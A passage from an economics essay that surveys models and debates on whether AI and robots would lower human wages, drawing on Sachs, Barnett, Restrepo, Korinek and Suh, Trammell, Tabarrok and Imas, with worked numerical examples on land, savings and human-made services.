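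In the simplest version, robots and workers make the same good. L workers with M ordinary machines produce MᵉL¹⁻ᵉ, where e measures how much machines matter to production. Each unit of savings invested in robots produces Θ. With one unit of labor, the wage is

w = (1 − e)(e/Θ)^(e/(1−e)).

The wage falls whenever robots improve (that is, when Θ rises). Savings move from ordinary machines to robots until both earn the same return, and workers with fewer machines produce less. But better robots also give savers a higher return, which makes people richer in old age. Workers lose in the long run if e/(1 − e) is larger than the share of income they save, so they are more likely to lose if they save little or if their work depends heavily on machines.

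The first simulation by Sachs and colleagues sets e at 0.33 and the savings rate at 30 percent. It also includes a second good that robots can't make, but this doesn't change the wage formula with the chosen numbers. Robot productivity then rises from 1.25 to 2. Workers lose because e/(1 − e) is 0.49, well above the savings rate of 0.30. The formula implies that machines per worker fall by half and the wage falls by about 21 percent. Later generations consume about 27 percent more in old age but 21 percent less while young, and the model gives more weight to the young years. Overall, their loss is equivalent to a 9 percent cut in consumption throughout their lives.

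Only one generation gains. The people who have already earned the old, higher wages when the better robots arrive get a 60 percent larger return on their savings. Everyone born later is worse off than if nobody had invented the robots.

Everyone in the model can invest in robots, including the people who end up worse off. Workers' retirement savings pay for the robots that lower their children's wages. Huemer dismisses the worry that owners will keep the robots to themselves, but in this model people would be better protected if the owners refused their money, because their savings would then have to go into ordinary machines.

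People can also end up better off in this model. In the version with two goods, robots can become so productive that people stop competing with them and make only the good that robots can't. As robot owners grow richer, they spend more on that good, so wages can rise. With the numbers from the first simulation, this leads to lasting growth once Θ exceeds about 7.6, roughly six times its starting value. People therefore become poorer when robots get somewhat better but can become richer when robots get vastly better, a pattern Sachs and colleagues call a "noisy U". AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) similarly argues that automation could help workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

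Workers could not count on this recovery under full separation. Wages recover because people who earn money from robots spend some of it on human work, and full separation rules out that spending. People who cut themselves off would avoid the fall in wages but also miss the later rise.

### Rules against selling

People who foresaw this could forbid sales of land and equipment to outsiders. In the valley, the farmers would then keep the field, the weavers would keep their customers, and everyone would live as before. Huemer's conclusion would be true, because the law would guarantee what he assumes.

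Under the rule, the landowner would lose 340 sacks a year, because she would receive 60 in rent instead of the 400 she could have had. The valley would lose 100, because the sale would have replaced a harvest of 300 sacks with income worth 400. These losses would rise as the machine economy grew. If the firm raised its offer tenfold, to the equivalent of 4,000 sacks a year, obeying the rule would lose the valley 3,700, more than twelve times its harvest. The landowner would have an enormous incentive to break the law or get it changed.

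Allowing the sale and taxing the landowner would protect the farmers just as well and leave 100 sacks to spare. Sachs and colleagues reach the same conclusion about robots. In their first simulation, a tax of about 70 percent on income from capital pays for a grant that keeps young people's incomes where they were before the robots improved. In the model, the old then have about 5 percent more to live on than under a ban on the better robots. In a second simulation, where robots improve repeatedly, some transfers also leave every generation better off than a ban on robots would.

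These comparisons leave out one advantage of a ban over a tax, which is that the valley can still feed itself whatever the landowner does. Once the field is a data center, the farmers depend on her payments every year. If she moves abroad with her money, or a new government cuts the tax, they have no land to go back to. Keeping the field means giving up 100 sacks a year, and a tenfold offer would make that loss much larger. Whether the security is worth the loss depends on how far people trust their government to keep collecting the tax.

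The rule would also be hard to write. If it covered only sales, the landowner could still lease the field to the machine firm for 99 years, or put it into a company and sell the shares. A rule against machine buyers wouldn't stop human buyers such as Musk or Altman. A rule about capital would have to cover savings too. Using the numbers from the first simulation, a saver who obeyed a ban on the better robots would get back 1.25 for every unit saved, while a neighbor who secretly invested in them would get 2.

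Obeying a rule against selling fields doesn't help much if landowners elsewhere sell. If the landowners in nine valleys keep their fields and the landowner in a tenth sells, all ten valleys have less wheat, and weavers in the nine pay more for bread. The nine landowners get higher prices for their wheat, but they also see the tenth grow far richer than they are.

Another difficulty is that people would want things from the machine economy. *What remains scarce after AGI* (Imas and Trammell, 2026) points out that people who provide services for each other would still spend some of their money on automated goods, so the human economy is not self-contained. The machine economy could be much closer to self-contained, because machines don't prefer services provided by humans. If machines wanted nothing that people made, people would have to pay with something they owned. A valley that sold 2 percent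 of its remaining land each year to buy machine-made medicine and clothes would leave its children only about half the land after 35 years, even though no single year's sales would look reckless. A ban on selling land would prevent this, but people who wanted the medicine would then have to pay for it with their work.

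## What human work would earn in trade with machines

If the people of the valley want machine-made medicine but won't sell their land, they have to sell their work. Some economists are confident there would always be buyers, because people keep a comparative advantage in something even if machines are better at everything. But a job won't help the farmers much if it pays less than their food costs.

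### Hot dogs and buns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labor to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, making them takes Freedonia 26 hours and Sylvania 50.

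Now suppose Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns in 45 hours. Each country still ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs. Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, even though Freedonia is better at making both foods.

This works because the two countries have different opportunity costs. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns, but Sylvania could make only 1.5. At a price of two buns per hot dog, Freedonia is therefore better off buying some of its hot dogs, and Sylvania is better off buying its buns.

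This calculation doesn't account for how much a Sylvanian needs to eat. Suppose Sylvania has one inhabitant, who needs all 30 hot dogs and 30 buns to survive the week and can't work more than 40 hours. He would need to work 50 hours without trade and 45 with it, so he would starve even though he gains from trade.

The calculation also assumes that he stays alive and keeps working. Suppose a Freedonian owns the field that grows his food. She could feed him from it in return for the 40 hot dogs he can make in a week, or use it to power machines that make 100. If she wants hot dogs, she will choose the machines.

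Freedonia might also prefer theft to trade. Trade saves it only one hour a week. If it cared only about its own working hours, it would take over Sylvania's kitchens as long as that saved three hours a week and Sylvania couldn't resist. Yudkowsky compares this to European settlers, who could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading with them.

### What happened to the horses

Albrecht (2026) reports in *You are not a horse* that the number of horses in the United States grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920. Railways spread during the same period, and a commenter on Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *What about the horses* suggests that steam engines at first made horses more productive. The horse population fell after cars, trucks and tractors arrived. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* puts it 70 percent below its peak by 1950 and 85 percent below by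 1960.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in something after trucks arrived, but their work also had to cover the cost of keeping them. Suppose a horse hauls ten loads a day at 20 cents each and costs a dollar a day to keep. Its owner makes a profit of a dollar a day. If trucks push the price down to 5 cents a load, the horse still has ten loads a day to haul, but it earns only 50 cents, which is less than the dollar it costs to keep. Its owner then has no reason to buy another horse when it dies.

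Economists often argue that new jobs will replace old ones because new technology lowers prices, people spend what they save on other things, and somebody has to make those things. An article from the World Economic Forum (2015) points out that the same argument would apply to the oats, apples and grooming that horses need. People did spend their savings from cheaper transport, but very little of that money went on horses.

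Demand for a whole class of workers can collapse despite comparative advantage, as it did for horses. To predict such a collapse for people, we need a reason to think AI would lower the value of human work in the same way.

### When workers multiply and land does not

Matthew Barnett gives such a reason in his article for Epoch AI. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means technology that can replace human workers in every task, including physical ones. Every AI worker then adds to the supply of labor. Total output is

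Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Tᶜ,

where L is the number of workers, human or AI, K is equipment, T is land or another fixed factor, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling workers, equipment and land together doubles output. In a competitive market, workers earn their marginal product, the extra output from one more worker:

w = aY/L = a A Lᵃ⁻¹ Kᵇ Tᶜ.

Because a is less than 1, the wage falls if the number of workers grows and nothing else does.

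Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. Suppose also that technology stays the same, the wage starts at $60 a day, and a person needs $10 a day to stay alive.

| Workers | Equipment | Land | Daily wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $60 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | $24 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | $9.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | $38 |
| 100 million | 100 million | 1 | $9.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | $60 |

If the number of workers grows a hundredfold and the stock of tools stays the same, the wage falls below subsistence, because a hundred workers now share the tools that one used to have. Barnett thinks such a shortage of equipment is possible early on, since the world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railroad network would take a huge effort.

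But AI workers could also build equipment. If equipment grows as fast as the number of workers, wages fall only because the amount of land doesn't keep up, and they fall slowly. In this example, workers and equipment have to multiply about 60 million times before wages are too low to live on. Output is then about 10 million times as large as at the start, and landowners receive a tenth of it. If land mattered more, with an exponent of 0.3, and equipment's exponent were reduced to 0.1, wages would be too low to live on after an expansion of about 400 times.

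Better technology raises wages. If a hundredfold expansion in workers and equipment lowered the wage, a 58 percent rise in A would bring it back to $60. Technology has outpaced population growth since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it may continue to do so for many years after AGI. But he argues that this must eventually stop, because even 1 percent growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, adding workers to the same land lowers wages. This is a good argument about the very distant future, but it is of little use for predicting wages in 2045.

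Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down, but when they fell below subsistence, workers starved, labor became scarcer and wages recovered. AI workers would remove this floor if they cost less to keep than people. A commenter on *What about the horses* puts a person's upkeep at 100 watts and imagines a better worker that runs on 10. If hardware were free, owners would keep adding such AIs until one more earned just enough to pay for its 10 watts. A person who did the same amount of work would then earn a tenth of what they needed to stay alive.

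Barnett thinks there is about a 1 in 3 chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. These odds are his guess, since the model doesn't produce probabilities. They already allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer them. They concern only wages, and Barnett thinks people might still live comfortably on investments, welfare or charity.

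### Paid what the computing power would cost

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less alarming result in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He also assumes that AI can do all work, given enough computing power. In his basic model, human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources, and computing power grows without limit.

In the model, machines and people are unlikely to divide the essential jobs between them. Suppose AI produced all the energy and people made all the deliveries. Energy production would keep doubling while the number of deliveries stayed the same. Soon an extra delivery would be worth far more than extra energy, so the owners of computing power would move some of it into deliveries. AI therefore ends up doing every kind of work the economy needs more of to grow, including work in which people have a comparative advantage. People can keep doing this work too, much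 as Freedonia keeps making hot dogs while it buys others from Sylvania.

Once AI makes deliveries too, nobody will pay a driver more than it would cost to use computing power instead. Competition also keeps employers from paying her much less, because whoever hires her frees up that computing power for something else. So in the long run,

wage = value of a unit of computing power × units needed to reproduce the work.

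Workers earn the most in whatever job would take the most computing power to reproduce. If AI can fill in forms easily, a nurse would earn more by calming frightened patients than by filling in forms. Some work that the economy can grow without, such as crafts or hospitality, may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the cost of the computing power needed to do it, because owners would automate it if it paid more.

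The following example shows what this could mean for incomes. It rests on three assumptions:

- Four billion people work.
- Reproducing one person's work takes 10¹⁷ calculations per second, which is within the range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ that Restrepo gives for a human brain.
- That much computing power produces goods worth $50,000 a year, however much computing power there is in total.

Each person then earns $50,000 a year, and all wages together come to $200 trillion. If the world's computers can do 4 × 10²⁶ calculations per second, they can do as much work as the whole human workforce, so output is $400 trillion and workers receive half. If computing power grows to 10³⁰, output rises to about $500 quadrillion and workers receive 0.04 percent of it. Wages stay the same, but labor's share falls toward zero because the rest of the economy keeps growing. Restrepo puts today's total computing power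 at about 10²¹ calculations per second, enough to reproduce the work of only 10,000 of these workers.

Better algorithms don't necessarily lower wages in the model, so the third assumption may be less generous than it looks, even though computing power usually gets cheaper. If every task came to need a thousandth of the computing power, each unit could do a thousand times as much work and would be worth a thousand times as much, so the wage would stay the same. A translator's wage would fall if only translation came to need less computing power. Restrepo expects sudden drops of this kind if computing power is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, because firms would automate each job as soon as they knew how. If computing power is scarce, wages change more gradually.

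Restrepo also proves that total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose we moved a small cross-section of workers into a zone without AI, where they would work as they used to and produce as much as they did before AGI. A competitive economy already arranges production efficiently, so moving them can't raise total output. They must therefore have been adding at least that much to output outside the zone, and their wages reflect what they add.

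This is close to Huemer's argument that people could go back to working for each other, and it has the same weak point. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he adds, wages and income from land combined would still rise. But wages alone might not, so the valley's landowner could gain while her tenants, who have only their wages, do not.

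### Collapse, recovery or growth

Wages could also collapse before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model machines taking over tasks in order, starting with those easiest to automate. Each advance frees workers to concentrate on the remaining tasks, which makes the economy more productive and can raise wages. But it also crowds them into fewer tasks, which lowers wages. Investment in new equipment pushes wages up, so what workers earn depends on whether saving, which funds that investment, keeps pace with automation.

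Suppose an economy has ten units of capital for every unit of labor. When machines can do half of all tasks, the capital is spread over that half and the labor over the other half, so each automated task gets ten times as much capital as each human task gets labor. Labor is scarce, so it earns a lot. When machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, each automated task gets as much capital as each remaining task gets labor. Labor is then no scarcer than capital, and a worker earns no more than a machine that does the same work, even though one eleventh of all tasks still require people. In one illustration, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks and then drop by about 85 percent.

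Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages would change over time under different assumptions about the tasks.

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year and never run out | They grow along with output, which rises about 2 percent a year |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
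| Machines can do everything after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Machines quickly take over many tasks, but an endless supply of hard ones remains | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| As in the first scenario, but production also needs a fixed factor that earns a tenth of output | They peak after about 10 years, and labor stops being scarcer than capital after 25 |

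The last scenario is the most worrying for people who expect new jobs to keep appearing, because wages fall even though people never run out of tasks that only they can do. The fixed factor can't grow, so each addition of equipment earns less than the one before, and investors stop building more while automation continues.

These simulations are better evidence about what drives wages than about how low they would go. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell criticizes how Korinek and Suh calculate the level at which wages settle. They start from a formula that fits the present economy, then make machines perfect substitutes for people while holding one of the formula's parameters fixed. Holding a different parameter fixed would be just as reasonable and could give a completely different wage. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the choice.

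Trammell's own conclusion is that full automation could raise or lower wages. Three of his formulas show why. In simplified form, with K machines, L workers and no further progress in technology, they give these results for a single worker as the number of machines rises from 0 to 99:

- Y = (√K + √L)²: the wage rises from 1 to about 11. Machines can produce without people, but the two still help each other somewhat.
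- Y = K + L: the wage stays at 1. A machine can replace a worker one for one, and neither gets in the other's way.
- Y = √(K + L): the wage falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Machines can again replace workers one for one, but everyone has to share something that doesn't grow, such as land.

In the first case, labor's share of output falls from 100 percent to about 9 percent while the wage rises elevenfold. So we can't tell from a collapsing labor share whether workers are getting poorer.

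Even if a robot could do a day's skilled work on a kilowatt-hour of electricity, human wages would not have to fall to today's price of a kilowatt-hour. Trammell argues that electricity would then be very valuable, so the owner of the power station could charge a lot for it. Wages would fall if growing numbers of robots left each worker with less land or energy to work with. They could also fall if investors moved their money from workers' tools into robots, as in the model by Sachs and colleagues.

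Barnett commented on the post that these were almost exactly the conditions in his own article. He and Trammell mainly emphasize different time periods. Trammell thinks land and other natural resources can't matter much in conditions close to today's, because they earn a small share of income. Barnett thinks they will matter a lot once the economy is vastly larger and has few inventions left to make.

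### Would people and machines stay different enough?

Tabarrok (2025) replies most directly to the pessimists in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. He writes that machines have taken over almost all the tasks people did in 1800, yet workers still receive 50 to 60 percent of total income. Over the past three centuries, population growth, cities and better transport have also brought the average worker into competition with many millions of others, including people who are better at every task. The average worker's wages still rose, because more talented people had better things to do than that worker's job. Tabarrok expects AIs to face the same kind of choice between jobs, because their supply will always be finite.

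But those human competitors also had to eat, so they could not go on working for less than a person needs to live on, and raising more of them took a long time. One commenter estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. Comparative advantage has not protected everyone from hunger even in an economy where all the workers are human. Another commenter on Tabarrok's essay notes that about one in five people in Africa is undernourished.

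Tabarrok's follow-up, *What about the horses*, is about whether AI would be a perfect substitute for people. He points out that AI could be better at everything and still not be one, because two kinds of worker are perfect substitutes only if one is worth the same number of the other in every task. Engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses because their advantage was about the same in hauling and plowing. An AI that could replace 1,000 software engineers but only two economists would be far from a perfect substitute. Even college graduates aren't perfect substitutes for other workers. Economists put the elasticity of substitution between the two groups at just under 2, whereas it is infinite for perfect substitutes. An elasticity of 2 means that if graduates' relative pay rises by 1 percent, employers use about 2 percent fewer of them relative to other workers.

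That difference matters a great deal in the models above. Trammell's first formula, in which wages rise elevenfold, has an elasticity of exactly 2. If we add Barnett's fixed factor and let equipment keep pace with AI workers, wages rise as AIs multiply whenever

c < 1/σ,

where c is the fixed factor's share of income and σ is the elasticity of substitution between AIs and people. If land earns a tenth of income, wages rise for any elasticity below 10. So if AIs differed from people only as much as graduates differ from other workers, Barnett's scarce land would not be enough to lower wages.

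A figure for human workers probably doesn't carry over to AI, though. In Tabarrok's example of an AI economist, owners use all their AIs to write software while AIs are scarce, and leave economics to people. Once there are enough AIs to do both, adding a human economist is worth exactly half as much as adding an AI, no matter how much better AIs are at software. People and AIs are then perfect substitutes at the margin, even though their relative abilities still differ from task to task. The same thing happens in Restrepo's model when AI takes over all the work that growth depends on. Differences in relative ability therefore protect wages only while machines are too few, or too limited, to do the jobs where people have a comparative advantage.

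Optimists can reply that AIs will stay scarce in the sense that using them for one task means forgoing another. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay on Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, claims only that people could always have well-paid jobs, not that they certainly will. A reader objected that AI would become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith answered that using fewer physical resources to make something doesn't lower its opportunity cost.

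For example, suppose a chip could either do a bookkeeper's daily work in an hour or earn $500 in that hour designing drugs. A firm would pay the bookkeeper up to $500 a day rather than use the chip. Now suppose chips become a thousand times cheaper to build. If another hour of drug design is still worth $500, she can still charge up to $500 a day. But if the extra chips use up the profitable drug designs and the next best use brings in $5 an hour, she can't charge more than $5 a day. The argument depends on valuable uses for computing power growing as fast as its supply.

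Even then, a high opportunity cost could hurt her. If an hour of computing is worth $500, chip owners can pay a great deal for the electricity and land it requires, and she needs both too. Smith accepts that people would be in trouble if they had to outbid AI for the energy and land their food depends on.

Tabarrok is also optimistic because people can use new technology, whereas a horse can't drive a tractor. They may also move up to supervising AIs, as heads of research labs or of firms staffed by machines. *Why I’m worried about job loss* objects that arguments like this assume most workers have judgment and inside knowledge that AI lacks. That may be true in some jobs today, but a superintelligence would probably be a better supervisor too. Tabarrok admits that his argument is "not a mathematical deduction". He worries most that robots will improve a great deal while AI's intelligence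 stalls, because machines would then replace many workers without making the economy much richer.

Albrecht argues that demand for human labor would disappear completely only if no spending paid for human work at any stage, from growing coffee beans to cleaning the café. Suppose AI did all the work in 85 percent of the economy, and human labor made up at least 30 percent of the cost of the rest. Workers would still receive at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent, of all spending. If the economy had grown twentyfold and labor's share had started at 60 percent, total wages would be at least 50 percent higher than before.

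This is a good reply to the prediction that human work will be worth nothing, but Barnett predicts only that it will be worth less than a person's upkeep. The example also assumes that people keep buying things made partly by humans, and that the economy grows enough to make up for labor's smaller share. If the economy only doubled, total wages would fall by 85 percent.

All these writers can accept comparative advantage. They disagree mainly about whether AI will be able to do every paid job, including the ones people are best at, with fewer resources than it takes to keep a person alive. If the land and energy that support one nurse could run ten AIs that each did her job as well as she does, and there were no spare land or energy, her wage would cover about a tenth of her upkeep. She could earn a good living if AIs stayed worse than her at part of the job, or if resources were so plentiful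 that nobody had to choose between her and the machines.

Tabarrok's argument is strongest if AI is excellent at some tasks and mediocre at others. People would do few jobs better than a superintelligence with capable robots, apart from those that customers want a human to do.

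## Living on human-made services, property and transfers

People whose work can't compete with a machine's could still live well by selling services that customers want from a human, owning part of the machine economy, or receiving money and knowledge from its owners.

### Work that customers want from a human

Starbucks could have automated much of its baristas' work years ago. It tried running its shops with more machines and fewer workers, but decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. The economist Alex Imas uses this example in *What will be scarce?* to introduce the "relational sector", the part of the economy in which customers pay partly for a human's involvement. He includes nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs and tailors.

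Imas expects AI to move workers into this sector much as machines once moved them off farms. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do today, although Americans eat more. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent more of their growing incomes on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over three quarters of such shifts between sectors, and changing prices about a quarter. So if AI makes most goods cheap, where people work will depend largely on what they want more of as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

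People might eventually have enough of human services too. Imas doubts this because he thinks people want things partly because others can't have them. Imas and Madarász (2024, *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*) tested the idea by auctioning a T-shirt made for the study. Participants could bid up to $15 (Chicago Booth, *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies*). In one group, anyone could bid. In another, people could bid only if they signaled that they wanted the shirt. In a third, the researchers barred some people at random, and those still allowed to bid made the highest bids on average. Imas reports that willingness to pay roughly doubled in these experiments when people learned that others would be excluded, even though the participants were anonymous and so weren't showing off.

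The T-shirt experiment doesn't show that people want human work, though, because rich people could satisfy the same desire with limited editions of machine-made goods. Imas also relies on a newer experiment with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 percent in value if it was the only copy instead of one of many, while an AI-made print gained 21 percent. But in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that the AI print was worth the same whether there was one copy or 500. Either result suggests that people see AI art as easy to reproduce. If the 21 percent figure is right, however, exclusive machine-made art would still have a market.

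Many other studies have found that people rate a work lower if they think a machine made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews such results for paintings, music and news headlines, and in one of the studies participants said they couldn't tell the human and AI works apart. It is less clear that people would pay more for human work. In a survey described in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 people and found no such premium. Everyone read the first half of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. The researchers told half the readers that AI had written it and the other half that Brown had. Readers who thought it was by AI rated it lower, but were willing to pay just as much to read the ending.

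Quality can also outweigh the preference for humans. *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* reports an experiment in which people rated advertisements by ChatGPT-4 above those by professional writers, and still did so, by a smaller margin, when they knew the source. Human-made models sell better than AI-generated ones at CGTrader, an online shop for 3D computer models. According to Fortune (2026), AI generated one in six of the uploaded models, but these made up only 2.6 percent of sales and about 1.1 percent of revenue. This may be because CGTrader's customers, who include architects and game designers, found the AI models worse, rather than because they prefer human work. In that case, human designers will lose this advantage as AI improves.

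Sellers also have a reason to pass off machine work as human if customers can't tell the difference. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that listeners enjoy and even prefer AI music until they learn where it came from. A musician who sells recordings would therefore need a way to prove that she made them. A bedside nurse wouldn't need such proof unless robots could pass for people.

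Even if buyers strongly prefer human work, the people who make it might not earn a living wage. Columbia Business School describes an exercise in which people valued art 62 percent less when it had an AI label. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a human's painting and up to $38 for an equally good machine-made one that sells for $1. The machine's painting is worth $37 more to her than it costs, so she will buy the human's only if it costs less than $63. A painter who spent 20 hours on it would earn at most about $3 an hour. If buyers became ten times richer and valued both paintings ten times as highly, while the machine's still sold for $1, he could earn about $31 an hour. The case for the relational sector therefore depends on customers getting richer.

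Imas says nearly 50 million Americans already work in relational jobs, but customers may not want a human for every part of those jobs. He told Patel that doctors spend much of their time on tasks like insurance forms, and that patients may want a human mainly to deliver the diagnosis and support them. If a nurse's patients need a human for only a tenth of what she does, a hospital could either employ a tenth as many nurses or give each patient ten times as much attention. To predict which, we would need data on how much more people would pay to keep a human in each part of a job, which Imas says nobody has collected.

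### A smaller share of a larger economy

Patel raised a more general objection with Imas and Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI. He expected the human economy to become an ever smaller share of the whole, because people buy machine-made goods but machines have little reason to buy human services.

The share of spending that goes to humans depends on the prices of machine-made goods as well as their quantities. If people bought a thousand times as many of these goods at a two-thousandth of the old price, they would spend half as much on them. Patel himself pointed out that the number of transistors in the world has grown perhaps a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. If people quickly had all the machine-made goods they wanted, most of their spending could go to humans even in a world full of robots.

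Trammell thinks this is possible but doesn't expect it, because inventors keep giving people new things to buy. He imagines someone in Mongolia centuries ago predicting that automation would soon give people all the yogurt, yurts and horses they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A reply under Imas's essay, evidently by Trammell, adds that the spending of today's billionaires is a poor guide to how people will spend in a much richer future, because billionaires can only buy what already exists.

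Imas considers singers and ballerinas too narrow a comparison, since doctors, tutors and financial advisers also offer human contact. But he accepts the main point. He told Patel that labor's share could fall to zero if new machine-made goods appeared fast enough and new human services did not. He had been more confident in his essay, where he wrote that human labor would remain a substantial part of the economy even if its share fell.

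As in Restrepo's model, a smaller share doesn't have to mean a smaller income. The landowner who sold her field earns the equivalent of 400 sacks of wheat a year, and the twenty farmers who used to rent it had 240 between them. If she hires them as cooks, gardeners and musicians, she has to spend 60 percent of her income to keep them as well off as before. If her income rises to 4,000 sacks, 6 percent is enough, so the farmers can buy as much as before even though their share has fallen by nine tenths.

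In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht argues that income from capital can keep growing until it dwarfs wages only if the return on capital always exceeds depreciation plus what savers require for postponing consumption, however much capital people have already accumulated. The return would eventually fall too low if capital had diminishing returns, for example because production needed scarce land. Even then, workers wouldn't necessarily gain what the owners of capital lost, because some of it could go to landowners.

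### Where the customers' money comes from

People can pay each other for haircuts and piano lessons with the same money over and over again, but what they spend on machine-made goods leaves the human economy. Suppose they spend a fraction m of their income on machine-made goods and the rest on each other's services. They save nothing, sell nothing to machines, and receive D a year from the machine economy in dividends or transfers. Their total wages W are then

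W = (1 − m)(W + D), which gives W = D(1 − m)/m.

If D is $1,000 per person and m is 0.2, wages are $4,000 per person. People have $5,000 each and spend $1,000 of it on machine-made goods, the same amount they received from the machine economy. Raising the price of haircuts wouldn't let them buy more of these goods as a group, because the hairdressers' extra income would come from their human customers. If D is zero, people can't buy any machine-made goods and have to make everything themselves, as in Huemer's argument.

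Human services can spread income from machines among people, but can't replace that income. A barista who owns no shares can still buy a machine-made drug if her customers own shares, or if they work for people who do.

A person who lives by selling services to the owners of machines will earn little if the owners don't spend. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg holds most of his wealth in Meta shares and would rather have the company build more data centers than take money out to spend. Building data centers employs people today, but once robots can do all of that work, people will earn money only from what owners consume.

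Imas replied that if owners kept accumulating capital, returns would eventually fall and they would have less reason to reinvest. He also said that most people don't want wealth for its own sake, and that rich industrialists of the past built libraries before they died. Patel and Trammell thought that a few exceptions would be enough, especially if people lived much longer or set up trusts that went on investing after their deaths.

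For example, suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn 10 percent a year. One spends half of her return, so her wealth grows by 5 percent a year. The other spends a tenth of his, so his wealth grows by 9 percent. After a century, he owns about 98 percent of their combined wealth and largely determines what the machines build. But she is about 130 times as rich as at the start and can spend 130 times as much on human services. The owners who save the most can therefore dominate the economy without reducing anyone's wages. People without property are in danger only if almost all owners save as much of their returns as he does, or if his purchases raise the prices of things people need.

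### Retiring on the machines' earnings

In Robin Hanson's scenario, people retire and live on their investments in the em economy. He told MIT IDE that humans as a group would be rich and rapidly get richer. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan summed this up on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that human ingenuity makes people ever richer, and Thomas Malthus argued that population growth keeps them poor. In Caplan's version, wages fall to what a robot needs, but people still live well because they own land, capital and huge numbers of robots.

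Some of the economists' readers disagreed that everyone would have to retire. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought the owners of ems would pay people well for massages and tennis lessons. Caplan's readers had more serious objections: one worried about people who had only their wages, and another thought artificial wombs might let the human population grow rapidly too, so that each person would inherit an ever smaller share.

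People could be rich on average while billions own almost nothing. Suppose the world's median adult owns $10,000 and investments grow by 30 percent a year for ten years, which multiplies them by about 13.8. The table also shows how much each person could then spend a year by using 4 percent of their wealth.

| Wealth at the start | Wealth after ten years | Yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 |
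| $10,000 | $138,000 | $5,500 |
| $1 million | $13.8 million | $551,000 |

Ten years of extraordinary growth would give the person in the middle about $15 a day, but only if she could leave her savings alone throughout. If she lost her job at the start and withdrew $3,000 at the end of each year, she would spend the entire return and still have only $10,000 after ten years. If she withdrew $4,000 a year, she would run out of money in the sixth year. Small savers therefore depend on keeping their wages until their investments have grown. Hanson thinks the change could take only five years once it begins, and recommends that everyone get assets or insurance beforehand.

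Her savings may also be in an asset that gains little from AI. Patel and Trammell noted that most Americans' main asset is a house, or part of one. Patel doubted that houses would gain much from AI, because their value comes largely from being close to other people. If her $10,000 were in a house that rose in value by only 3 percent a year, it would grow to about $13,400 in ten years. A commenter on Caplan's post predicted instead that land rents would soar, which would help homeowners but ruin many tenants.

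If she bought an index fund, which holds shares in many companies, she wouldn't have to guess which ones will profit from AI. Patel worried that most of the gains might go to a few private companies whose shares ordinary people can't easily buy. Trammell was less concerned. He said private companies make up well under 20 percent of the total value of American companies, excluding the tiny ones, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably sell shares to the public before long. *Keeping capital is the challenge* raises a different problem, that investments will keep their value only if investors can still get reliable information.

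The value of a 30 percent return also depends on what she wants to buy. As Trammell explained, one robot might become many robots by next year while the number of ballerinas stays the same. Suppose $10,000 pays for 500 hours of nursing today, at $20 an hour. If nurses' wages also rise 13.8 times in ten years, her $138,000 will still pay for 500 hours. She could buy far more machine-made goods than before but no more human care. The nurse, though, might live well on those higher wages without owning any shares.

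### What it would cost to support everyone

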